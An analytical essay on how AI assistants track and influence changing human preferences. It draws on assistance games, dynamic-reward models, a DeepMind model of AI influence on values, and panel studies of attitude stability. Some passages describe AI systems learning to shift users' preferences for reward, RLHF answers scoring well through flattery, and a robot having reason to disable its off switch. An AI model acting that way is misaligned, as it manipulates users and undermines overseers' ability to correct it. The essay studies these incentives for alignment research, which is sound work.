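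Suppose σ, the system's uncertainty about what the merger is worth to Ingrid, starts at 0.5, and the true value drifts at random with a standard deviation of 0.5 a month. Independent variances add, so σ reaches 1 after three months, since √(0.25 + 3 × 0.25) = 1, and 2 after fifteen months. Over the fifteen months, the gain from asking rises from 0.004 to 0.40. If the time and annoyance of a question outweigh any gain below 0.08, the system should leave Ingrid alone at first and check again after about three months, when drift has made it uncertain enough to justify asking. The right interval depends on the kind of preference, and could be a week for staff rotas and years for invoice layout.

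This works only if the system accounts for changes in what people want. If it treats their preferences as fixed, each month of data makes it more confident, so it has less reason to ask even as the need to ask grows. Exaggerating its uncertainty would not be a good fix, because it would then ask Ingrid about every column width. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that a robot programmed to be less certain than the evidence warrants defers more but produces less value, and that the loss is greater when it has more actions to choose from.

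People also judge badly. The paper's example is a toddler riding alone to preschool in a self-driving car, who should not be given an off switch. For less extreme cases, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues model a person who makes mistakes, mostly when little is at stake. Suppose Ingrid is rushed and has about a 27% chance of blocking an action worth 1 to her. In that model, asking her still gains about 0.21 when σ is 2, but loses about 0.23 when σ is 0.5. In the second case, the system does better for her, by its own estimate, if it acts without asking.

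That is reasonable if the system is confident because it is right. But a system that missed a change in what Ingrid wants may be just as confident. When she blocks something she used to approve, it will tend to treat her refusal as an error, although the refusal may be its best evidence that she has changed. Keswani and colleagues ran into the same ambiguity with their kidney choices, but here the system also has an incentive to conclude that it is right.

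The game also assumes that Ingrid answers. Suppose she is on a flight, and the merger doesn't go ahead unless she approves it. With σ at 2, asking beats acting at once only if she replies more than about 72% of the time. With σ at 0.5, the figure is 99.6%. A designer can reduce this problem by having the system do something reversible while it waits, such as showing the merged calendar next to the old ones. Software makes that fairly easy, though a message to four hundred clients is harder to take back.

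Hadfield-Menell and colleagues mention another limitation of their game, which is that the robot learns what the human wants only from her decision. If the robot has other sources of information, it may have a reason to disable its off switch, learn what it can from them, and then decide for itself. An assistant that reads Ingrid's email and live calendar would have plenty of other sources.

None of this satisfies someone who thinks Ingrid has a right to decide. The robot defers to her because her answer is useful, so it would gain nothing by asking if it could predict her perfectly.

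### Updating constantly on one person

The argument from speed depends on how long preferences last. If Ingrid keeps a layout for a year and the system needs ten minutes to change it, the rebuilding time hardly matters. Most of the lag then comes from noticing that her preference has changed and finding out what she wants instead. Speed helps less with passing moods. A fast system can switch off every reminder on Friday afternoon and restore them on Monday, but some clients will have missed their appointments by then.

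Machines can also consult people far more often than most institutions do. *Are Humans 'Human Compatible'?*, a review of Stuart Russell's *Human Compatible*, cites his complaint that each voter contributes about one byte of information every few years, while the government acts on its own goals in between. An AI assistant could ask its user something every day, and learn from the user's ordinary work without asking.

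In *Guardian Angels*, written in mid-2026, the writer Gwern Branwen proposes giving each person a language model trained to imitate their values, preferences and personality. It would start with their emails, chat logs and other writing, then keep training on everything new. Gwern complains that today's assistants don't learn permanently from corrections, so an hour spent correcting one is wasted. The personal model would incorporate each correction into its weights.

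When such a model is unsure, it asks its user. Gwern suggests measuring its uncertainty by running several versions of the model side by side and seeing how much they disagree. The questions would be frequent at first and then decline to a few hard ones a day. Gwern thinks they should never stop, because a model that never asks is badly calibrated, incompetent or not on its user's side. Gwern expects this to allow more than 99% autonomy, but not 100%. On this view, developers can leave the general problem of keeping an AI's values stable unsolved, as long as the model drifts too slowly to matter much within one human lifetime and asks its user when in doubt.

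Under Gwern's proposal, as in the off-switch calculation, the model asks fewer questions as it learns, but drift keeps some of them worthwhile. The proposal is less suited to changing wants because Gwern wants the model to train on each answer so that it understands the point "forever". This is useful for a lasting preference but harmful for one that Ingrid will drop next year, so the model would have to learn that some answers expire. Gwern also proposes a chronological log of every interaction, which a developer could use to retrain the model with more weight on recent entries, though this would also give more weight to temporary moods, such as Friday's bad mood.

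Constant training can also introduce errors. Gwern thinks that mixing in some old data largely solves the problem of models losing old abilities as they learn new ones, though other researchers dispute this. But *Guardian Angels* acknowledges that models often use facts learned through extra training less well than the same facts in their context, and that they can miss negations. This matters because many changes of mind are negations, such as "appointments no longer need a room". Gwern's remedy is to have the model analyse and restate new material before training on it.

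Another risk is that the model will learn from its own guesses about Ingrid. If it drafts her emails and she approves them without reading closely, those drafts become training data about her. Outsiders would struggle to notice this. Gwern argues that only the user can judge whether the model is faithful, and rules out public benchmarks for that reason. Ingrid would therefore have to keep checking the system, even though its main attraction is that it lets her stop paying close attention.

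Privacy is the other main objection, and Gwern takes it seriously. The model would hold its user's most sensitive data. In the United States, people lose much of their legal privacy protection when they hand data to a company, while a computer at home is exposed to thieves and relatives. Gwern proposes a dedicated, tamper-proof server that the user reaches over an encrypted connection. That could protect Ingrid from the hosting company, but her staff and clients may still not have agreed to have their messages used to train a model of her.

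Cost may limit who gets such a model. Gwern estimates that training while working costs more than three times as much as ordinary use, and advises designers to aim for a system that costs over $1,000 a month in 2026, expecting prices to fall. There is little evidence yet that the idea works. Gwern has founded a startup to pursue it and was exploring a first prototype in the summer of 2026, trained on about a gigabyte of Gwern's own text. Few people have written that much, so a test on Gwern would be weak evidence of how well the method works for someone like Ingrid.

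## The case that machines also change what people want

The two camps described so far consider only whether a machine can keep up with what Ingrid wants. The third camp points out that the machine helps change what she wants.

Suppose two veterinary practice owners who want the same things buy different assistants. One assistant keeps suggesting ways to fit more appointments into the day, and after a year its owner cares mostly about full calendars. The other keeps suggesting longer appointments, and its owner comes to care about time with each animal. Both owners are pleased, and neither assistant lagged behind its owner's wants during the year, so measuring lag can't show which did better. On this view, a machine could bring about different wants, and "keeping up" has no clear meaning until somebody decides which of them it ought to serve.

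### Rewards that depend on the person's state

The standard model of machine decisions is the Markov decision process, or MDP. It has a set of states, a set of actions, a transition function that gives the probability of each next state, and a reward function R that scores each step. A policy is a rule for choosing actions, and the best policy has the highest expected total reward:

R(s₀, a₀, s₁) + R(s₁, a₁, s₂) + … over H steps

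Here s is the state, a is the action, and H is the horizon, the number of steps that count. For Ingrid's assistant, the state might be the calendar and its settings, the actions might be changes to them, and the reward might be her ratings.

*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) extends this to the Dynamic Reward MDP, which adds a variable θ for the person's "cognitive state", meaning anything that affects how she rates things, including her preferences, beliefs and moods. Each θ has its own reward function, R_θ. The transition function now gives the probability of the next θ as well as the next s, so the machine's actions can change the person as well as the calendar. In the assistance games of the previous section, θ stayed fixed while the robot learned it.

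A single step can now have several scores. Ingrid might rate a packed calendar 8 in January and 2 in June, and the mathematics doesn't determine which rating counts. Carroll and colleagues call a problem "normatively ambiguous" if no policy is best by the standards of every cognitive state the person could reach. A programmer who treated θ as one more part of the state, with a single reward function that depends on it, would still have to choose whether to score the step by Ingrid's θ before it, after it or at some other time.

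### How changing someone can pay

In one of the paper's examples, a system decides at each step whether to show a man called Bob conspiracy theories. If it does, he becomes or remains a conspiracy theorist. If it does nothing, he returns to his natural state. His ratings depend on which state he is in:

| Bob's state | System shows conspiracies | System does nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Natural | −100 | 10 |
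| Influenced | 100 | −100 |

Suppose the designers assume that Bob's preferences are fixed, and train the system to maximise the sum of the ratings he gives at each step. Over ten steps, doing nothing earns 10 × 10 = 100. Showing him conspiracy theories at every step earns −100 on the first step, because natural Bob hates them, but influenced Bob then gives nine ratings of 100. The total is 800, so training favours the policy that changes his preferences.

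Training reinforces whatever sequence of actions raises the total, and Bob's reactions are part of the environment, so the system can learn to change him without having that goal or any concept of his preferences. Carroll and colleagues argue that recommender systems trained by reinforcement learning work like this, because they add up clicks and other engagement, whatever state the user is in at the time.

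The 800 combines ratings from natural Bob and influenced Bob, who disagree. Natural Bob would rate ten steps of conspiracies at −1,000 and ten steps of nothing at 100. Influenced Bob would rate them at 1,000 and −1,000, respectively.

The result depends on the ratings chosen for the example. If influenced Bob rated conspiracies at 5 instead of 100, converting him would never increase the system's total reward. Carroll and colleagues also analyze a simplified case in which the person can change only once and can't change back. They prove that the incentive appears over a long enough horizon if the changed person's average reward can exceed the best average available without the change. Their examples contain no data on real people, so they show that the incentive can exist, but not how common it is.

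A company that counts clicks already puts one Bob's 100 and another Bob's −100 on the same scale, though a sceptic might also doubt that they belong there. The company counts a click from the converted Bob as much as one from the original.

### Which self should count

If adding up current ratings gives bad results, designers need another rule for whose ratings to use. Carroll and colleagues compare eight rules, including real-time reward, the one that led to Bob's conversion.

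Real-time reward scores each step by the preferences the person has at that step. Designers could keep that standard but shorten the horizon to a single step, which is called myopic reward. A system that ignores the future has no reason to try to change Bob, because converting him doesn't increase reward until the third step. But other kinds of influence bring reward immediately. A one-step system will choose clickbait, which gets a click now and loses the user's trust later. A longer horizon can account for that loss, and YouTube explored longer horizons partly for this reason. Shortening the horizon therefore removes some bad incentives but creates others, and it also makes the system less capable.

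A stricter rule, constrained real-time reward, allows only policies under which the person's wants develop exactly as they would have without the machine. This rule protects Bob, but in most of the paper's examples it favours only doing nothing. Even telling Ingrid a useful fact could break the rule, because θ includes beliefs.

Designers who distrust a person's current preferences could use the earlier ones. Under the "initial reward" objective, the system learns the person's standards once, at the start, and applies them throughout. It can still have a reason to influence the person, even though changing those standards wouldn't affect its score. If Bob is already a conspiracy theorist when the system learns his standards, it will keep him one, and if he recovers by chance, it will convert him again over his objections. Carroll and colleagues call this "reward lock-in". Retraining the system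 periodically may not help, because a locked-in Bob will express the same preference each time.

An assistant that acts on a person's original preferences can also change them. In an example the paper adapts from the philosopher Derek Parfit, Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, even though it wouldn't make him happy. His assistant could motivate him to become one, and by his original standards it should. But living as a poet makes him hate being one, and he then rates every further step at −10 while the assistant keeps encouraging him.

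Final reward judges the machine's actions by the person's later preferences, on the grounds that people judge better in hindsight. But the machine can influence those preferences. Even with one step, showing Bob a conspiracy theory scores 100, because Bob judges it after it has influenced him, while doing nothing scores 10. Carroll and colleagues think ordinary RLHF resembles this rule, since contractors judge an answer after reading it. An answer can then score well by flattering them, sounding authoritative or hiding information.

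Two more rules score the machine by the wants of a self that may never exist. Natural-shifts reward scores each step by what the person would probably have wanted by then without the machine. This lets Ingrid's standards change as her practice ages, but it gives a tutor or therapist no credit for helping people do better than they would have done anyway. It doesn't help Derek either, because without the machine he would still want to be a poet. Privileged reward uses whichever self the designers consider correct, such as a calm and fully informed one. The designers have to defend that choice, and the machine may still lead the person away from the self they chose.

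The last rule, ParetoUD, allows a policy only if it is at least as good as doing nothing by the standards of every reachable self. Among the policies that pass, designers choose one that they can't improve for one self without making it worse for another. Repairing a double-booking bug would probably pass. Recommending home visits would fail if any reachable version of Ingrid would rather the assistant had kept quiet. In Bob's case only doing nothing passes, and the same is likely wherever a person could come to hold sharply opposed views.

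Carroll and colleagues also argue that no formula could get every case right. Their example gives Diana exactly the same ratings as Bob but a different story. She is tired and scrolling on her couch, and an AI personal trainer can nudge her to exercise. She hates this until she is energised, and then she wants it. Many people would approve of nudging Diana but object to converting Bob, yet a rule based only on ratings and transitions has to treat the two cases alike.

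One objection is that the numbers omit relevant facts, such as whether the system deceived Bob. The paper accepts this but argues that designers probably couldn't collect all of them. That argument is stronger for a social network than for a booking tool. Designers can forbid a system to lie to Ingrid without deciding which version of her counts, but that rule wouldn't have distinguished the two practice owners' cases, because both assistants may have been honest.

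### Weighing the selves

According to *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms*, the philosopher Richard Pettigrew argues in his 2019 book *Choosing for Changing Selves* that a rational choice should follow a weighted combination of the values of a person's past, present and expected future selves.

Bob's numbers show how much the weights matter. Give some weight to Bob as he is now and the rest to the Bob he will become, and let each judge all ten steps. If the system does nothing, he stays the same and the score is 100. With equal weights, converting him scores

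0.5 × (−1,000) + 0.5 × 1,000 = 0

so the system should leave him alone. If the future self has 60% of the weight, converting him scores 0.4 × (−1,000) + 0.6 × 1,000 = 200, and the system should go ahead.

Unlike the single-self rules, weighting reflects the fact that people make sacrifices for their future selves and keep some promises to their past selves. But Pettigrew's account concerns how a person should choose when her own values will change. When Ingrid decides to retrain as a surgeon, she brings about her future self and has to live as that person. If an assistant steers her toward that decision, it affects which future self gets a share of the weight, and someone other than Ingrid may have set the size of each share.

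Carroll and colleagues remain cautiously optimistic. They point out that people help friends whose wants are changing, usually in acceptable ways, without a theory of which version of the friend to serve. They hope that AI systems can reach similarly acceptable compromises, even if no policy is best.

### Assistants that hold people back

The system in Bob's example pushes him somewhere new. A machine could also change the course of people's wants by holding them where they were. Researchers at Google DeepMind model this in *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms*. Their simplest version has one user, one assistant and two equations:

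change in V per step = α(M − V) + w(E − V)

change in M per step = λ(V − M)

V stands for the user's values, M for the assistant's picture of them, and E for the values that would serve the user best in current conditions. Experience moves V towards E at rate w. The assistant updates M towards V at rate λ, and conversation with the assistant draws V back towards M at rate α, which measures the assistant's influence.

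The default settings are w = 0.05, λ = 0.1 and α = 0.1. Suppose conditions drift steadily in one direction. Without the assistant's influence, the user eventually trails E by 20 times the drift per step, because closing 5% of that gap each step is just enough to keep pace. The assistant's picture of the user trails the user by 10 times the drift per step, so an influence of 0.1 pulls the user back by one step's drift every step. The user then has to make up two steps' drift each step, which doubles the gap to 40 times the drift per step.

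Sudden changes show the same pattern. In simulations with a whole population of users, the DeepMind team shifted E by 0.8 units and counted the steps until average utility, a score for how well people's values fit their conditions, returned to 90% of its old level. Recovery took longer as influence grew, and much longer when α was above 0.25 and λ below 0.1. The two equations give an idea of the scale for a single user:

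| Influence (α) | Lag behind a steady drift, in steps of drift | Steps for the slowest part of a shock to fade by 63% |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20 | 20 |
| 0.1 | 40 | 46 |
| 0.5 | 120 | 128 |

In another simulation, the team applied a shift of 1.5 units at step 30 of a 150-step run. Users with α at 0.1 recovered quickly. Those with α at 0.5 stayed far from E but kept using their assistants heavily. The team describes them as trapped, but "delayed" may be more accurate, because the paper proves that every shock eventually fades in its basic model. The two equations imply that more than a third of the gap would remain after the 120 steps following the shift, so a longer run would have shown more of the recovery.

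The users keep relying on the assistant because it still seems to fit them. When preferences drift steadily, the gap between the user and the assistant's picture of the user is the same however strong the assistant's influence is. The DeepMind team calls this a "trust trap", because people in the model decide how much to use the assistant by how well it fits them, and it can fit them closely while both fall behind. Users who check only the fit would not notice the problem.

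However, the harm is small at the default settings. For one user in a steady drift, the model's utility score, which has a maximum of 1, falls from about 0.99 without influence to 0.98 with it. The harm becomes serious with stronger influence, larger shocks or faster drift. It also compounds if institutions follow what people value, because conditions (E) then change more slowly. For instance, if institutions adapt at the same rate as users learn, conditions change at half their independent speed without AI influence and at a third of their independent speed with an influence of 0.1.

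The equations also give some support to the view that machines will keep up. With α at 0.5, raising the assistant's learning rate from 0.1 to 0.5 cuts the lag from 120 to 40. An assistant that updated instantly would have no outdated picture of people's preferences to pull them towards. The DeepMind team warns, however, that very fast updating could make real systems oscillate, as an assistant would if it adjusted to every passing mood.

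The model's conclusions depend mostly on two assumptions. The first is that each set of conditions has a single best set of values, so lagging behind it is always a loss. Suppose pet owners come to expect replies at midnight, and vets who resist have more trouble with their clients. In the model, those vets are maladapted, though they might say they had kept a sensible value under pressure. The paper acknowledges that it can't distinguish helpful changes from harmful ones, and that a pull towards older values could protect people if, say, a society began to abandon human rights.

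The proposed remedy also depends on E. It weakens the assistant's influence when the user's values are far from the best ones and restores it as they get closer. To do this exactly, the assistant would have to know what the user ought to value. The paper calls the mechanism an abstraction and says a real system would need substitute signals.

The other assumption is that assistants pull on people's values at all. The researchers wrote this pull, α(M − V), into the equations, so the model can show what follows if assistants draw people towards their past values, but not whether they do. The paper calls α "alignment strength", on the theory that people trust a closely matched assistant and so absorb more from it. But an assistant could carry out Ingrid's wishes exactly and barely affect them, particularly if it mostly moves appointments and rarely discusses what matters to her. Experiments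 would have to measure the size of α.

### How far conversation moves people

*AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* cites three experiments showing that AI can shift people's opinions. In a randomised experiment by Jakesch and colleagues (2023), people wrote with the help of language models that favoured one side of a policy issue, and their own views shifted measurably. Salvi and colleagues (2025) compared GPT-4 with human debaters and found that, when the model had basic demographic information, it was more persuasive than the humans 64.4% of the time. Costello and colleagues (2024) found that when people who believed a conspiracy theory discussed it briefly with an AI, their belief fell by 20% on average, and the effect lasted at least two months.

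The experiment on conspiracy theories is the best evidence of a lasting effect and also complicates the third camp's case. The AI moved people in the opposite direction from Bob, and many of them may be glad it did. This still counts as influence under Carroll and colleagues' definition, because θ includes beliefs and the people would have believed something else without the conversation.

None of the three experiments shows that AI changes lasting preferences. They measured opinions and beliefs, and a person can change her mind about a policy or a conspiracy theory without wanting anything different in her own life. Two months is long for a follow-up but short compared with years of daily use. The 64.4% figure measures how often GPT-4 was more persuasive, not how much anyone's opinion changed or whether the change lasted. The experiments also tested systems that took a side, so they don't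 test the third camp's more distinctive worry, which is that an assistant with no position to promote will change people as a by-product of trying to please them.

*Constructive Alignment* draws on evidence from social media, where exposure is longer. In an experiment on 689,003 Facebook users, changing what people saw in their feeds shifted the emotions they expressed. In another, people who deactivated Facebook before the 2018 US election consumed less news, became less polarised and reported greater well-being. This suggests that a system can affect what people attend to and how they feel without trying to persuade them. However, the evidence is only indirect for assistants, and an improvement in well-being does not show that people's preferences changed.

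A direct test would assign some people to use an assistant for a year and others to go without, then compare what each group chooses when no assistant is involved. The comparison group is essential because people's wants change even without an assistant. Such a test will get harder to run as people without an assistant become unusual.

### Governing how wants form

If machines can't avoid influencing people, developers could try to control how the machines do it. *Constructive Alignment*, by Max Kanwal and Caryn Tran, proposes making this the central task of alignment. They divide preferences into four layers: short-term wants, practical goals, commitments tied to a person's identity, and abstract values. They model all four as changing over time, along with the person's beliefs. In their proposal, the system should try to improve the person's well-being within certain limits on how it changes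 her.

One limit is "inner coherence". At each step the system estimates how much the layers disagree about what to do, and the total disagreement over time must stay below a set tolerance. In the paper's example, someone works longer hours to support their family until the work harms the family. An assistant could help them revise the goal of earning more so that it again serves their commitment to their family.

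Another limit, "reflective endorsement", requires that the person looking back from the end of the period not regret what happened by more than a set amount. Kanwal and Tran also want people's values to stay based on accurate beliefs and protected from manipulation.

Some of these limits have the same problems as the eight rules. Reflective endorsement relies on the final self, and a fully converted Bob would look back with no regret. He might also pass the coherence test if his wants, goals and values now agreed. He would probably fail the requirement for accurate beliefs, but the owner who came to prefer full calendars to time with each animal would meet it, because she has made no factual mistake. Her case depends on what counts as manipulation, and people disagree about that even when no machine is involved.

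A more basic objection is that the proposal gives the machine or its maker a say over what people should want. Someone has to define well-being, decide how to measure conflict between the layers and set the tolerances. Kanwal and Tran write that designers and institutions determine how an AI presents information and frames options. A company making these choices could decide that Ingrid's attachment to long appointments conflicts with her financial goals, and have the assistant "restore coherence" by helping her care less about them.

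One answer, found in Kanwal and Tran's argument, is that no design is neutral. Any assistant makes some choices easier than others and so affects what people learn to want, even if its developer ignores this influence or chooses not to govern it. Societies also shape preferences on purpose, through schools and anti-smoking campaigns, for example, and often regard this as a duty.

In one extension of the DeepMind model, the assistant's picture of its user also drifts towards a fixed set of values chosen by the developer. Suppose two groups have no contact, their circumstances favour values of +1 and −1, and the developer's values are at 0. At the default settings, if the developer's values weigh as much as the user's in that picture, the groups end up at +0.5 and −0.5. The developer has halved the difference between them, perhaps without intending to.

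This is a reply to people who think developers could avoid influencing what people want. It doesn't show that developers should have the authority that Kanwal and Tran's limits would require. Voters can see an anti-smoking campaign and elect a government that will end it, whereas an assistant's influence is private and can differ for every user. Carroll and colleagues point out that companies also have commercial reasons to favor some preferences over others.

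Limiting how an assistant may influence people would require less authority than limiting what values they end up with. A developer can forbid deception, make the assistant say when it is trying to change someone's mind, and let users turn off such attempts, all without deciding how much Ingrid should care about long appointments. These rules still allow plenty of honest influence, but it is easier to check whether an assistant follows them than whether Ingrid's values have become more coherent.

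Users could also set some of the limits themselves, which would be closer to the "meta-preferences" that Russell recommends. Carroll and colleagues open their paper with an example of the difficulty. Alice, who has health problems, asks her assistant to refuse any future request for unhealthy food. Later she tells it to forget that and order her a burger. If the assistant refuses, it holds her to a preference she says she no longer has, but if it agrees, the limit doesn't protect her in the situation she set it for.

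## How fast wants change, and the lag that follows

How fast an AI system has to update depends on how fast people's preferences change. Measured rates vary widely, partly because moods change faster than convictions and partly because researchers count different things as a change. Someone who answers a question differently on Thursday than on Monday may have changed their mind, or may have been unsure both times.

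### Over days

In the kidney-allocation experiment, Keswani and colleagues described each hypothetical patient by eight features, such as years on the waiting list, number of children and past violent crimes. The sessions were about 45 hours apart on average, and each included the six repeated pairs twice. On average, participants departed from their own more common answer to a repeated pair between 6% and 20% of the time, depending on the pair.

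A system that treats every departure from a person's usual answer as a change in what they want will do badly. Suppose someone gives their usual answer 80% of the time and the other answer 20% of the time, at random. A system that always predicts the usual answer is wrong 20% of the time. A system that repeats the person's latest answer is wrong whenever two successive answers differ, which happens 2 × 0.8 × 0.2 = 32% of the time.

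To find out whether people's reasoning had changed, the team fitted a statistical model to each person's 60 choices in each session, estimating how much weight the person gave to each feature. These weights can stay steady even if someone wavers on close calls, but they will change if the person stops caring how much a patient used to drink. The researchers then applied each person's models to 10,000 random pairs of patients and measured how often the models from different sessions agreed, after allowing for chance.

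The team divided the 404 participants at the median on both measures. In one group of 55 people, answers to the repeated pairs varied but the models held fairly steady, which looks like noise. Another 49 people answered the repeated pairs consistently while their models shifted, which looks more like altered reasoning.

Most participants were harder to classify because they were either steady on both measures (147 people) or unsteady on both (153). A model fitted to only 60 choices will shift if the choices are noisy, so inconsistent answers can look like changing reasoning. Splitting participants at the median also labels about half of them unsteady on each measure, however small their changes were.

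Timing gives better evidence of real change. Two models of the same person agreed less when the sessions were further apart, which should not happen if noise were the only cause of disagreement. The correlation between gap and agreement was only −0.12, so some people's reasoning probably did change within two weeks, but the effect was small compared with the ordinary variation in their answers.

This instability made people harder to predict. Neural networks trained on one person's choices at a time, using the Bradley–Terry formula, had an error rate 16 percentage points higher for people who were unsteady on both measures than for people steady on both. A version of GPT-2 trained on everyone's pooled choices had a smaller gap of 5 points, but predicted every group worse than the individual models did.

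Keswani and colleagues also trained individual models on a single session and tested them on later ones. For the people who were unsteady on both measures, errors increased with the number of choices made since training in three of the four sessions they tried. Noise alone wouldn't make errors grow over time, so this too suggests that some people's preferences were changing. However, the participants were laypeople making hypothetical choices, and transplant doctors might be steadier. Also, only about a third of those who passed the attention checks completed enough sessions to be included.

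### Over weeks

In *HorizonBench*, Li, Paranjape and colleagues (2026) followed 160 people for 13 weeks to make a test of AI assistants more realistic. The participants completed seven surveys about two weeks apart and gave 83,024 ratings in total. In each survey, they described a new experience they had planned for the next two weeks, picked six of their preferences that it might affect, and rated each on a seven-point scale. Two weeks later, they reported whether the experience had happened and rated the same six preferences again.

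The researchers had all six ratings from both surveys for 470 events that had happened or were under way. They counted an event as changing someone's preferences if between two and five of the six ratings moved by at least three points, enough to go from neutral to one end of the scale. By that standard, 17.5% of the events changed preferences (95% confidence interval 13.2% to 21.9%). The figure rises to 69.6% with a threshold of one point and falls to 6.6% with a threshold of four.

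Taken at face value, 17.5% of 470 events is about 82 large shifts among 160 people in twelve weeks, or an average of one per person every 23 weeks. This count leaves out shifts that followed unplanned events or had incomplete ratings. It also includes shifts in any part of a person's life, so the preferences that matter for one booking tool would change less often.

Some of the 82 shifts must be noise, because people don't always give the same rating twice even when nothing has happened to them. Suppose that noise alone moves each rating by three points or more with probability p, independently of the others. The chance that two to five of the six ratings move that far is

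1 − (1 − p)⁶ − 6p(1 − p)⁵ − p⁶

With p at 0.13, this comes to 18%, which matches the reported figure while assuming no real change in preferences. Random errors with a standard deviation of about 1.2 points in each rating would make p that large. That is a lot of noise for a seven-point scale, but not absurd.

However, noise spread evenly over all the ratings doesn't fit the other results. It would produce an average of 2.2 large moves per qualifying event, but Li and colleagues found 2.6. If the errors follow a bell curve, about 70% of events should also qualify at a threshold of two points, but only 45.7% did. The large moves are more concentrated in particular events than evenly spread noise would produce. Real changes would have that effect, but so would a minority of careless raters, or a participant who filled in one whole survey in a bad mood.

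A comparison with events that never took place would help settle this. Participants also rated preferences tied to trips and plans they later delayed or cancelled, but Li and colleagues left those events out of the estimate. If ratings changed almost as often after a cancelled trip as after a completed one, the trip probably wasn't the cause.

Two weeks is also too short to show whether a change lasts. Ingrid might come back from a conference enthusiastic about home visits and lose interest within a month. The participants kept rating the same preferences in later surveys, so the published data could show how many of the changes lasted. But the participants may not represent most users of AI assistants, because about 87% worked in data annotation or AI training and all but one were under 40.

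### Over years

Sociologists have better data on whether changes last. The General Social Survey, a long-running survey of American adults, interviewed several groups of people three times each between 2006 and 2014, about two years apart. *Measuring Stability and Change in Personal Culture Using Panel Data* (Kiley and Vaisey, 2020) uses the answers to compare two accounts of how people change. In the first, people update their views and keep the new ones until something else changes them. In the second, adults have settled views, and any departure is temporary or a survey error.

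The two accounts make different predictions about the third interview. Kiley and Vaisey estimated

expected third answer = constant + β × [φ × second answer + (1 − φ) × first answer]

where β measures how well the earlier answers predict the third, and φ is the share of the weight that goes to the more recent one. If people update and keep their new views, the second answer should be a better guide than the first, and φ should approach 1. If they return to a settled view, the two answers should be equally good guides, and φ should be 0.5.

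For most of the 183 questions and scales, φ was between 0.5 and 0.6, so an answer from four years earlier predicted a person's current answer almost as well as one from two years earlier. About 40% showed no evidence of lasting change.

Kiley and Vaisey's worked example is a question about whether abortion should be legal after rape. Of 2,259 people, 257 changed their answer between the first and second interviews. If all those changes were temporary or mistaken, about half of the 257 should have repeated their new answer at the third interview. Instead, 147 did, about 18 more than half, and Kiley and Vaisey take this as evidence of lasting change in less than 1% of the sample.

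That estimate is probably too low, because the half expected to repeat their new answer would already include some of the people with lasting changes. If 37 people had changed for good and the other 220 split evenly, 147 would have repeated their new answer. But 37 people are only 1.6% of the sample.

People did make lasting changes on some subjects. All six questions about gay rights showed evidence of lasting change, at a time when the issue was prominent in American politics. Habits that other people or physical objects help to maintain, such as going to church or owning a gun, also changed more durably than private attitudes. On some questions, such as whether most people can be trusted, the evidence of lasting change disappeared after age 30.

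φ was highest for the question about confidence in the leadership of the executive branch. It was 0.95 in the group whose first two interviews fell on either side of the 2008 presidential election, and 0.57 in the group interviewed entirely under Barack Obama. Many people may have kept the same standards for a president and applied them to a different one. Ingrid's opinion of the company that texts her could change in the same way if the company had new owners, and an assistant would be wrong to conclude that she no longer cared about reminders.

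A second method gave even stronger support for settled views. In *A Model-Based Method for Detecting Persistent Cultural Change Using Panel Data*, Vaisey and Kiley (2021) analysed 536 sets of answers, treating each group of interviewees separately. Settled views fitted better in 71% of the sets and active updating in 16%, while the rest were inconclusive. The test favoured updating wherever there was good evidence that even a few people had changed permanently, so the 16% is not the share of people who changed. Vaisey and Kiley caution that the results are little guide to what people would do if their circumstances changed.

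Four years may also be too short to catch people as they marry, have children or retire. Lersch (2023), in *Change in Personal Culture over the Life Course*, therefore used 428 measures from six long-running surveys in five countries. People did change in lasting ways as they moved through life, but these changes were small compared with the stable differences between people, and answers fluctuated substantially from year to year. A later preprint, *Quantifying the Importance of Change for Understanding Differences in Personal Culture*, describes a consensus in the field that most attitudes and values have low rates of lasting change in adulthood.

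Most people's views change slowly, which supports the economists Stigler and Becker's claim that tastes are stable, at least over a few years. So an assistant shouldn't discard a four-year-old note about someone's values merely because it is old. However, these surveys ask about politics, religion and social life, and a person may keep an opinion about abortion much longer than a preference about their calendar.

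Public opinion can change even if few individuals change their minds, because younger people replace older ones. The rise in US support for same-sex marriage is one of the largest shifts that pollsters have tracked. In 1996, Gallup found that 27% of adults thought it should be legal (Fortune, 2026). Support reached 71% in 2022, an average rise of about 1.7 points a year. It was still 71% in 2023 but had fallen to 65% by May 2026 (FOX 7 Austin, *Support for same-sex marriage hits new low, poll shows*, 2026).

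Even this fast change is hard to see from one year to the next. Gallup interviewed 1,001 people in 2026, which gives a margin of error of about three points either way. That is nearly twice the average yearly rise, so one new poll can't show whether the rise has continued at its usual pace or stopped. A model that tracked only the national average would also miss differences between groups. Fortune reports that views among Democrats and independents are largely stable, while only 37% of Republicans now support legal same-sex marriage.

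### Over the life of a project

A project's rate of change depends heavily on what one counts. Suppose Ingrid's booking tool has 100 requirements, and each has a 2% chance of changing in any month, independently of the others. After a year, about 22% of the requirements will have changed at least once. But the chance that at least one of the 100 changes in a single month is 1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰, or about 87%.

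Someone could therefore describe the same project as fairly stable or as almost always out of date. Most of the specification stays the same through the year, which helps a system that can revise one part without disturbing the others. A system that has to rebuild everything after any change would start again almost every month.

Counting changed requirements has other weaknesses. A renamed button counts as much as the decision to allow appointments without a room. The count may also mix changes in what the client wants with changes made to comply with new laws, correct misunderstandings or fix the builder's mistakes. It includes only the changes that somebody wrote down, so it would miss the receptionist's invented Room 9. A count might be low because the client's wants are stable or because the client has given up asking.

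### Following a steady drift

Suppose a system keeps an estimate of what Ingrid wants and corrects it a little each time it observes her. If m is the estimate, y is the new observation and r is the fraction of the gap that the system closes, the rule is

new m = old m + r × (y − old m)

Now let her want drift by v between observations. At first the estimate falls behind. As the gap grows, the corrections get bigger, because each one is a fixed fraction of the gap. The gap stops growing when the correction equals the drift:

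r × lag = v, so lag = v / r

A system that closes a tenth of the gap each time will therefore trail by ten steps of drift, as the assistant's estimate of its user's preferences did in Google DeepMind's model of AI influence. Without noise, the best choice would be r = 1, that is, adopting whatever Ingrid last said.

But her answers do contain noise, and a larger r lets more of it into the estimate. If each observation has a random error with standard deviation σ, that error enters the estimate with weight r and then shrinks by a factor of 1 − r at every later step. Adding up the effects of all past errors gives

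typical error² = (v / r)² + σ² × r / (2 − r)

The first term is the squared lag and the second comes from the noise.

Suppose Ingrid's preference for home visits over clinic appointments, measured on a scale from 0 to 1, rises by 0.01 a week. The system asks her about it weekly, but her answers vary with her mood and the wording of the question, with a standard deviation of 0.3. These numbers are invented for illustration.

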